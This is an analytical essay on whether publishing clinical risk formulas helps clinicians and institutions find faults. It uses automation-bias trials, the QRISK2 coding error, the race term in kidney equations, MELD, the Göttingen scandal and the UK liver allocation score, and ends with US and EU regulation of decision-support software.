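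Showing the formula also didn't lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where accepting its price unchanged would have been more accurate. On average, people with a model priced these apartments more accurately than people without one, but less accurately than the model alone. On the unusual apartment with two bathrooms, people with a model did worse than people without one. Much of the harm therefore came from seeing a wrong price at all, and seeing the formula increased the harm.

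We should be careful about applying this to medicine, because the participants were lay people who earned a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 however well they did. A doctor who has treated hundreds of people with pneumonia is more likely to notice an unusual case and has much more reason to care. On the other hand, the participants' task was easier in some ways, since the formula had only two inputs and an obvious flaw, and nobody interrupted them while they worked.

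### Clinicians and wrong AI advice

The best-known experiments on clinicians tested opaque models. Some added an explanation, such as an image highlighting the areas of a scan that influenced the model. Such an explanation hints at the reasons for one prediction but doesn't give the clinician a rule to work through, so these trials can't show whether a readable score would have done better. They do measure automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion.

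University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial led by Sarah Jabbour. The 457 clinicians in the trial read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They were right 73.0% of the time without a model's help. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them.

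The explanations seem to have recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. Clinicians who saw them still did clearly worse than they had without AI. Jabbour pointed out that an explanation can only help a clinician who understands it.

Other trials found similar or larger losses. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors,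 that advice contained planted errors in three of the cases.

The table includes these two trials, the 2023 trial and a later one by Jabbour's group. Each trial measured accuracy differently, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Participants | What they saw | Compared with | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | A suggested rating | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
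| Very experienced radiologists | A suggested rating | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Hospital clinicians, 2023 | Predictions | No AI | 73.0% | 61.7% |
| Hospital clinicians, 2023 | Predictions with explanations | No AI | 73.0% | 63.9% |
| Hospital clinicians, 2025 | Predictions | No AI | 62% | 50% |
| AI-trained doctors | Written advice | Correct advice | 84.9% | 73.3% |

The last row understates the effect of a wrong answer because only half of the cases contained one. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points across all six cases. If all of the loss came from the three cases with wrong answers, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the errors.

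A language model can also cite sources for its advice, which gives the doctor something to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors whose first answer was wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% without one. But doctors whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% without one.

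The citation may not have caused all of that difference. The physicians judged whether a citation supported the advice, and a wrong answer is probably harder to catch when the literature seems to support it. Still, the study gives little reason to expect doctors to catch errors just because they can check the reasoning. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) similarly found that written explanations led clinical experts to rely far too much on an AI system, although such explanations could help when combined with visual ones.

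Some studies are more favourable. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites one in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI highlighted areas of the X-ray. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which the gain from explanations was smaller. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, a further increase that could be due to chance.

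Trials with planted errors also contain far more errors than a good model would make. In the lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Twelve readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, or one for every ten errors. It's unclear which way planted errors bias the other results, because frequent errors make the total harm look larger but may also make doctors more suspicious than usual.

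Hospitals could try to hide unreliable predictions instead of counting on clinicians to notice them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Wrong scores cut the accuracy of their treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. When the software withheld the wrong scores and told clinicians that the model "defers to you", accuracy was 55%.

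The clinicians no longer gave more unnecessary treatments than they did unaided, but they left out a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% unaided. Some may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it was not information about the patient's condition. Real software would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide.

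### A published formula with the wrong inputs

All these experiments gave people correct facts about the case. In general practice in England, a published formula produced wrong scores for years because its inputs were wrong.

QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and British GPs use it to decide whom to offer statins. It became open-source software in 2010, so anyone could inspect the formula or build it into other programs (Digital Health, *QRISK2 goes open source*, 2010). The software company TPP had built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, the patient record system that about 2,600 practices used.

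To save time, the calculator filled in its fields from the patient's record. GPs' software stores diagnoses as codes from a standard list, but QRISK2 used a list called Read 2 and SystmOne used one called CTV3, so someone had to match the codes between them. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that the tool lacked some codes before the company integrated it, and that errors in matching the two lists made the problem worse.

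Suppose a patient has an irregular heartbeat that doubles their risk, and the calculator doesn't recognise the code for it. The formula treats the patient as not having the condition, and a true risk of 14% appears as 7%. The guideline threshold for offering a statin was 10%, so the doctor would probably not mention one. (The numbers are invented, but the real errors also went in both directions. The British medicines regulator, MHRA (2016), confirmed that patients' scores could have been too high or too low.)

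Knowing the formula would not have helped the doctor in this example, because the formula was correct and did count an irregular heartbeat. A doctor who recalculated the score from the fields on the screen would have got the same wrong answer. One who knew that QRISK2 includes irregular heartbeats might even have felt reassured that the score had allowed for it. The doctor could have found the error only by comparing QRISK2's fields, of which there are about 15, with the patient.

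Geddes explains in *In full*, an NHS England letter to the affected practices, that scores were unaffected if the clinician had cleared the calculator and entered the facts by hand. The clinician then supplied the diagnosis directly, so the faulty code matching played no part. The online version of QRISK2 was unaffected for the same reason. But entering data by hand has its own risks. Thomas and Thimbleby (2018) found in *Computer Bugs in Hospitals* that the 2016 online version accepted numbers containing two decimal points without a warning.

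The fault went back to 2009. TPP discovered it in April 2016, according to the letter, which doesn't explain what prompted the discovery. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports GP leaders as saying that pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months before that. At the end of April practices received lists of patients who might be on the wrong treatment, and in May the regulator directed TPP to disable the calculator. The regulator said the problem was in "the interaction between QRisk2 and TPP", according to Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016). A corrected version was ready by June.

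TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 per practice, needed their records reviewed. Far fewer were probably harmed. The average difference between the old and corrected scores was fairly small, and the main danger was to people whose corrected score fell on the other side of a treatment threshold. A GP seeing one patient at a time would have had little chance of noticing errors that small.

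Readers could not tell from the published formula whether TPP had implemented it correctly. Thomas and Thimbleby note that the published study validating QRISK was purely numerical and assumed correct inputs. They also criticise the open-source code, which gave its inputs unexplained names such as "fhcvd" and did not check the data it received. Simple checks would have caught an impossible blood pressure, but probably not a missing diagnosis, because "no" is a valid answer. In 2018, the online calculator could also report a risk when nobody had entered any data. If a user pressed the reset button, it filled in the details of a 64-year-old white non-smoker and gave a risk of 12.3%.

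ClinRisk, the company that developed QRISK, warned about this kind of error in the licence for its next version, QRISK3. It said it couldn't stop other people from "getting the inputs wrong, or just poor programming", and made users responsible for checking that their copy gave the same results as the original. To catch faulty codes, that check would have to start from patients' records. If testers had typed the same values into SystmOne's calculator and the original, the results could have matched even though the codes were wrong. In a better test, a person would read a sample of records, enter the facts by hand and compare the results with the automatic scores.

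### Where readability might still help

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and the best-known advocate of interpretable models, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use such models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her position implies that the trials on clinicians are not evidence against readable rules, because they tested explanations of opaque models. That is true of Jabbour's 2023 trial, where the clinicians never saw a rule they could work through.

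That argument is less effective against the apartment experiments, which showed people the real formula. An advocate could reply that the formula was badly designed. Rudin's definition, as quoted in *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, lets a model count as interpretable if its form respects what people know about the subject. A designer who knew about apartments could have limited the value of extra bathrooms, which would have removed the mistake. But this works only for flaws the designer foresees, and the hope was that users would catch the others.

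Readability probably helps more when a rule has few inputs. A doctor can keep CURB-65's five items in mind, but not all of QRISK2's. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula did worst at guessing its predictions and at pricing ordinary apartments. But reducing the formula to two facts didn't make people noticeably better at correcting its large mistakes.

Checking also takes time, though the evidence on time pressure is thin. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found clear cases of automation bias at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these cases more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse, though there were too few cases to be confident about either finding. Checking the arithmetic of a rule as short as CURB-65 takes seconds, so most of the time would go on confirming the facts.

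The SystmOne case shows why the clinician also needs a source for those facts other than the calculator. A doctor who counts a patient's breaths can catch a wrong respiratory rate in the record, but a GP who relies on the record for a diagnosis someone else made 15 years ago is less likely to notice that the calculator has missed it.

It may also help to form a judgement before seeing the score. In Jabbour's 2025 trial, clinicians read each case before seeing the AI's scores but were not asked to commit to a diagnosis first, and wrong scores still misled them. In the third apartment experiment, participants were asked for an estimate first, and the visible formula did no harm. The medical evidence on whether the order matters is less clear. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came first or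 second.

A first judgement is also less independent if the clinician already knows the rule. In an earlier version of their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction. When people had seen the two-fact formula on previous apartments, their first estimates were already closer to the model's. A doctor who has used CURB-65 for years may likewise form a first impression by adding up the same five items, in which case the doctor learns very little when the score agrees.

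Finally, software could warn clinicians when a patient is unlike those the score was built for, as the red message did for odd apartments. A CURB-65 calculator could show a question about chemotherapy before the total. Someone has to identify these kinds of patients in advance, and a readable formula makes that easier. The apartment researchers, who were looking for faults rather than pricing a particular apartment, designed their trick apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing how much another bathroom raised the predicted price.

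## Does a published rule help institutions find and correct its faults?

Outsiders can search a published clinical score for faults, as the apartment researchers did with their pricing model. With the score's formula and a set of old records, they can recalculate every patient's result, remove a term they object to, count the decisions that would have changed and try a replacement on the same patients. They don't need the developer's permission, and because the records are old, the work doesn't delay anyone's care.

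This is a stronger case for readable rules than the hope that doctors will catch errors at the bedside. But publishing QRISK2's formula did not reveal the wrong codes in SystmOne, and an outsider who finds a fault still has to persuade someone with the power to fix it. Formulas that ration organs are a good test because they nearly determine who receives an organ, and registries record what happens to patients on the waiting list.

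### The race term in kidney tests

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the United States, adults can start accumulating waiting time for a donated kidney once their GFR is 20 or lower or they start dialysis. Waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets a kidney, so starting late can delay a transplant.

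For a man with raised creatinine (in mg/dL), a widely used equation from 2009, called CKD-EPI, was:

GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

The earlier MDRD equation, from 1999, had a similar multiplier. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* explains that Black participants in previous studies had higher average creatinine than other participants with the same measured GFR. The developers therefore raised Black patients' estimates to match measured GFR.

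Take a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.7. Without the last term, the equation gives him a GFR of about 18, and he can start to build up waiting time. If the laboratory has him down as Black, the estimate becomes:

18 × 1.159 ≈ 20.9

The multiplier kept a Black patient's estimate above 20 until the rest of the formula gave 17.3, so he had to wait for his kidneys to get worse before his estimate reached 20. Someone losing two points a year would take about 16 months to fall from 20 to 17.3.

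The race term was visible in the published equations for estimating kidney function, and many American laboratories printed two results on each report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. The term still stayed in the equations for 22 years, from 1999 to 2021. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, American organisations began to reconsider it in 2019, after concern about its use had grown.

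Critics argued that race is a social category and a poor indicator of a person's biology, that hospitals had no standard way to record it, and that the term made no sense for people of mixed ancestry. They also objected to its effect on access to transplants. But deleting the term and leaving the rest of the equation unchanged would have caused a different error. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites evidence that the equation would then underestimate kidney function in Black adults. An estimate that is too low can lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug or reduce its dose.

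In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which compared 26 approaches over ten months and heard from patients as well as specialists. One alternative was to measure cystatin C, a blood protein that allows an estimate without reference to race, but the test is fairly expensive and many laboratories don't offer it. As *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts, the task force recommended a new creatinine equation, refitted without race. For the same man it gives:

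142 × (3.7 / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^50 ≈ 19.1

He qualifies under the new equation, but refitting moved some of the error onto other people. A white man of the same age whose old estimate was 19 now gets about 20.2, so he has to wait to qualify.

Removing race from the equation for estimating kidney function makes little difference for most patients. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the old and new equations in 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. Estimates fell for people of African descent and rose very slightly for the other groups, and nearly everyone stayed on the same side of the threshold for kidney disease. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found a minimal effect on the dosing of diabetes drugs. Neither result is much evidence of how the change affects the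 few people close to a transplant threshold.

One reason doctors tolerated the race multiplier for so long may be that its 16% adjustment looks minor beside the usual accuracy standard for GFR estimates. Researchers count an estimate as accurate if it is within 30% of the measured value, so anything from 14 to 26 is acceptable for a patient whose measured GFR is 20. But the multiplier raised every Black patient's estimate, whereas ordinary errors go in both directions.

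### Giving the waiting time back

The task force could only recommend changes, but the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplant hospitals, could require them. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* records that its board banned race-based estimates in June 2022 and, from January 2023, let hospitals correct the waiting times of patients already on the list. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* adds that every kidney programme had to look for affected patients and apply for corrections on their behalf.

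This kind of repair depends on having the formula. A hospital could take a patient's old creatinine results, recalculate each estimate without race and find the date when it would first have fallen to 20. With a proprietary model, the hospital would have needed the vendor's help. The correction also had to rely on race, the category it was meant to remove, because only candidates registered as Black or African American could qualify, according to HRSA, the government agency that oversees the network.

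According to the American Kidney Fund, more than 21,000 people gained an average of just over a year and a half of waiting time, a total of more than 30,000 years. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) describes a study led by Rohan Khazanchi, in which the policy was associated with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients. That is a modest gain for so much returned time. Extra waiting time moves a patient up the queue without adding any kidneys, so some other patients must have waited longer. The returned time also came too late for anyone who had died or become too ill for surgery.

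### MELD and the women it underrated

In liver allocation, a score largely determines a patient's place in the queue. American hospitals have used the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) for this since 2002. Its developers had built it to predict survival after a procedure that relieves pressure in the liver's veins, and the transplant network adopted it to rank patients by their risk of dying soon without a new liver. The original formula is:

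MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that the liver normally clears, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and ln is the natural logarithm. Values below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 4.0 counts as 4.0. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.0 scores 15.

Women have less muscle than men on average, so they produce less creatinine, and the same reading means worse kidneys in a woman. The 2021 kidney equation shows by how much. A woman with a creatinine of 1.1 has about the same kidney function as a man of her age with 1.4, but MELD gives the man more points:

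9.57 × ln(1.4 / 1.1) ≈ 2.3

*Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* reports that MELD can score women up to 2.4 points too low. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites large studies in which women on the waiting list had 30% higher odds of death than men. Women were less likely than men to get a transplant before MELD was introduced, and the gap grew from 9% to 14% afterward.

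Researchers found this fault by counting what happened to women on the list, and the published formula then helped explain the result. Reading the formula for suspicious terms would not have revealed the fault, because MELD had no term for sex. The kidney equation had the opposite problem, since it included a patient characteristic that critics wanted removed. Researchers had reported women's disadvantage under MELD by 2008. In 2016 the network added blood sodium to the score, which *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* says made the disparity worse. The correction, MELD 3.0, took effect in July 2023.

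MELD 3.0 gives women 1.33 extra points, adds albumin, changes the weights and lowers the cap on creatinine to 3.0. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* reports that it ranks patients only slightly better overall than the previous version, with an AUROC-type measure of 0.869 compared with 0.862. The benefit is concentrated among women, with 15% moved to a more accurate risk group compared with 4% of men. The 1.33 points offset only about half of the creatinine shortfall calculated above. That may still be the right amount, because the developers estimated it from waiting-list deaths, not kidney function alone.

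The first results are disappointing. *Sex-based survival disparities persist*, published in 2026, found that waitlisted women's survival hadn't improved. Survival over 180 days was lower for both sexes than under the previous score, which suggests that something besides the formula had changed, such as how ill patients were when they joined the list. No score can fix another problem, noted in *New Developments and Challenges in Liver Transplantation*: women generally have smaller abdomens, so fewer donor livers fit them.

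### When doctors game the score

Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have failed can have a misleadingly low reading. MELD deals with this by setting creatinine to 4.0 for anyone who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week. Compared with a reading of 1.0, that is worth:

9.57 × ln(4.0) ≈ 13.3 points

Recorded dialysis would raise the score of the patient in the earlier example from 15 to 28. A doctor who wanted to move that patient up the queue could record dialysis that never took place. The lower cap in MELD 3.0 reduces the gain only slightly, to about 12 points.

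In 2012 the public learned that the university hospital in Göttingen had reported false dialysis treatments to Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in Germany and several other countries. An anonymous caller had reportedly raised the alarm a year earlier. A commission led by the German Medical Association then audited the country's liver transplant centres and found systematic breaches at four: Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and one in Munich. The number of organ donors in Germany fell by more than a quarter between 2011 and 2013, so the scandal probably also harmed patients at other hospitals.

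The formula was working as designed, so the reforms dealt with the people supplying its inputs. Several doctors from different departments had to agree on each listing, auditors visited hospitals regularly, and in 2013 parliament made it a crime to falsify waiting-list data. In 2015 a court acquitted the surgeon at the centre of the Göttingen case, partly because the falsification hadn't been a crime when it happened.

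Because the formula was published, doctors could work out exactly how much a false entry would raise a patient's priority. Keeping it secret would have given little protection, though, because any liver specialist could guess that kidney failure raises priority. The auditors could also use the published formula to see which entries to check. They could compare the dialysis reported to Eurotransplant with the hospital's own treatment records.

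### Exceptions as a formal override

MELD also allows exceptions to the calculated score. A patient with early liver cancer may have nearly normal blood results and therefore a low score, even though the tumour could soon grow too large for a transplant to help. The hospital can request exception points to raise the patient's priority.

According to OPTN's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*, a national board reviews the requests, and if it refuses one, the hospital can appeal to a team of nine randomly selected board members. For conditions that come up often, OPTN's *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* sets out standard exceptions, which patients receive automatically if they meet published criteria.

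Requesting an override this way is slower and more careful than dismissing a drug alert. The doctor has to make a case to people who don't know the patient, and the request stays on record. Reviewers who see the same argument many times can turn it into a rule, much as Meehl's sociologist might eventually add a term for broken legs to his formula. The rule can then be checked against results. In 2003, for example, the network cut the points for liver cancer because its first allowance had proved too generous.

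### Britain's Transplant Benefit Score

Britain chose a more ambitious formula. Since March 2018, a national scheme has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to named adults according to their Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). For each liver, software calculates for every suitable patient:

TBS = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of the public body that runs the scheme, lists the 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that go into the score, but doesn't give their weights.

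In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe the experience of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient whom the *Financial Times* interviewed in 2023. She learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it. When she asked the health service how it worked, staff told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, entered her own details and saw how strongly the score depended on age.

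The main cause is that both predictions stop at five years. If a new liver would give a 30-year-old another 40 years and a 65-year-old another 15, the formula counts at most five for each. The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data weren't readily available. A patient group had warned officials in 2015, three years before the launch, that the five-year limit would undervalue transplants for younger people.

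Harrison and his colleagues later modelled the effect using data from patients assessed in Edinburgh. The two age groups in the table were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease. All figures are medians, in days.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

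The second row barely differs between the groups, so the score ranks patients almost entirely by how soon they are likely to die without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even though they are too well to meet the minimum standard for joining the list.

Ranking patients by urgency is defensible, and MELD also does it. The working group that recommended the score in 2014 wanted to minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joined it. The cap serves the first aim better than the second. BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60, and that NHS Blood and Transplant defended the system as saving lives.

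Deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, but the later record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, though the pandemic disrupted some of those years.

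A second fault affected people with liver cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This lowered their chance of being offered a liver, because the score predicted that they would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer. A small tumour roughly doubled their predicted survival. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score, and they were 58% more likely than other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

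Both halves of the formula were ordinary regressions, which a statistician can read. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the fault was still hard to see because the developers had fitted separate models on different data for patients with and without cancer. Each set of weights could look sensible on its own, and the absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both models.

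NHS Blood and Transplant updated the weights in October 2022, and its own simulations suggested the new weights would give cancer patients fairer access. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. The monitoring review doesn't explain why, but doctors control admissions, so this input was open to the same kind of manipulation as dialysis.

The scheme's use of age took longer to be addressed. In April 2025 seven patient organisations responded to a formal review of the scheme. Their requests included independent checking of the formula, a clear account of its weights and another look at how it treats age (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). By September the review had a draft, which PSC Support's *NLOS* summarises. The draft proposed a simpler, need-based score, exception points, an appeals process and a calculator for patients. It also proposed that age should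 no longer count without adjustment.

At the turn of 2026, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 letter about cancer, is one of the two people leading that work. The policy in force from October 2025 still ranked patients by TBS.

### What led to the corrections

The four faults took very different lengths of time to fix:

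| Fault | In use from | Changed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race term in kidney estimates | 1999 | 2021 | The formula itself |
| MELD's underestimate for women | 2002 | 2023 | Women's outcomes on the waiting list |
| TBS and liver cancer | 2018 | 2022 | National monitoring, then simulation |
| TBS and age | 2018 | Not by October 2025 | Patients' warning, then simulation |

The race term was the most visible fault and lasted the longest. Anyone could read it, but for two decades no organisation with authority over kidney testing treated it as a problem. The quickest correction came where one body collected the outcomes, reviewed them regularly and could change the formula. By the time Attia and colleagues published their simulation, national reports had shown how badly cancer patients were doing, and the new weights had been in use for five months.

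The same body, with the same data, left the age effect uncorrected for much longer. A likely reason is that the scheme was doing well on the measure its managers watched most closely, deaths on the waiting list. Outcome data reveal a fault only if someone measures the right outcome, and a count of deaths within a year misses the decades of life that younger patients lose. Practical obstacles also contributed. According to the charity PSC Support, the review found that some agreed changes to the scheme had gone more than five years without being implemented. The charity called for better computer systems.

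Publication helped most when people outside the institution disagreed with its goals. Meredith needed a working calculator to see what the score did to someone her age, because a chart of average outcomes wouldn't have shown this. People can also object before a rule takes effect. According to Stanford HAI, American officials published successive plans for allocating kidneys. A 2008 plan aimed to maximise the years of life gained, which put older patients at a disadvantage. One patient with an inherited kidney disease objected that, after looking after his kidneys for years, he would lose priority because he had reached old age before needing a transplant. The transplant network dropped that plan and a later one that also relied on age. The process took about a decade, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that a far worse system stayed in place meanwhile.

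A rule can also be public, easy to understand and unpopular for years before anyone changes it. Britain gave adults priority over children for hearts from donors aged 16 or over until December 2026, when NHS Blood and Transplant changed the rule under pressure from doctors and families (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026).

These cases can't show how much faster institutions correct published rules than secret ones. They are all well known because someone found the fault, and similar faults in unpublished formulas may never have come to light. Researchers exposed the faults of the first Epic Sepsis Model without its formula, by comparing its alerts with what happened to patients. But when OPTN ordered hospitals to correct the kidney waiting list, the hospitals had to work out what a different formula would have given each patient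 years earlier, which they could not have done from outcome data alone.

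## What does this record imply for AI assurance?

AI assurance means gathering and checking evidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use. American law leaves much of that checking to the clinician who reads the output.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration reissued in January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. Software has to meet four conditions:

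- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional "independently review" the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

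For the last condition, FDA recommends that developers disclose what the software is for, which patients it suits, which facts it uses and how staff should obtain them. Developers should also explain in plain language how they built and tested it, whose data they used and what results they got. For each patient, the software should show anything relevant to the recommendation, including missing or unexpected values.

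The formula isn't on this list. FDA applies the same advice to proprietary software and accepts a summary of the general method, such as statistical modelling or machine learning. A vendor could apparently keep its weights secret and still qualify, provided clinicians can see the inputs and the main reasons for a recommendation. One of FDA's examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails both conditions because its developer doesn't say exactly which facts it considers or which of them influenced the advice.

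Software for urgent decisions can't meet the last condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. FDA also cites automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt came, and holds that it increases when they have to act quickly. FDA therefore doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for a tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same tool would remain a regulated device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Any software that raises an alarm for sepsis also remains a regulated device.

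### Does the exemption fit the evidence?

FDA has good reason not to rely on a hurried clinician's review. Its assumption that a clinician with enough time can review the basis for a recommendation, and so avoid depending on it, is weaker. Participants in the apartment-price experiments worked without time pressure, yet those who could read the formula were, if anything, worse at correcting its biggest mistakes. GPs could look up every weight in QRISK2, but they had no way to see that their software had lost some of a patient's diagnoses.

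Two of FDA's recommendations have some support. FDA advises developers to point out unexpected values, and in the apartment study a similar measure, a red warning about odd layouts, improved people's estimates. FDA also advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overload, and the study's researchers blamed overload for their result.

The law's wording adds to the problem because the exemption depends on what the developer *intends* the software to make possible. FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but it doesn't recommend tests that give clinicians wrong advice and count how many notice.

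The sepsis alert with the best trial result, SCREEN, was for urgent use. Similar software would be a device in the United States, even though a nurse can add up its three points in seconds. FDA's policy can still be right, since hospitals can use devices and someone should examine urgent alerts closely. But the example shows that having time to review a score doesn't determine whether it helps. If SCREEN's alerts saved lives, they probably did so by bringing staff to the bedside, which didn't require anyone to check the reasoning behind the score. By contrast, drug interaction warnings can qualify for the exemption, although prescribers often dismiss them.

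### Who reads the label?

Another American rule required vendors to disclose much of the same information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the record software that hospitals use. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to make 31 facts about the tool available to its users. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists some of them, including who developed and funded the tool, what it is and isn't for, and what data the developers used to train and test it.

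The requirement for these disclosures, often called model cards, is about to end. ONC published a rule in October 2026 that drops them, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, gives its effective date as 28 December. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a physician's blog. ONC had first proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, but removed only 14.

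ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC is probably right about the clinicians, but most commenters opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. The history of clinical scores supports them, because the people who found the faults in EuroSCORE and MELD were working with pooled records, not treating a patient at the time.

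In the United States, FDA exempts software because clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, but ONC is dropping a disclosure rule partly because clinicians seldom review such information. If ONC is right, FDA's exemption protects patients less than it appears to.

A vendor that wants the exemption still has a reason to disclose the information FDA recommends. To get the remaining information, such as who funded a tool or how the vendor will monitor it, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts. Large hospitals can probably insist on this more easily than small ones.

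### Europe's delayed requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The Act became law in 2024, but this article doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

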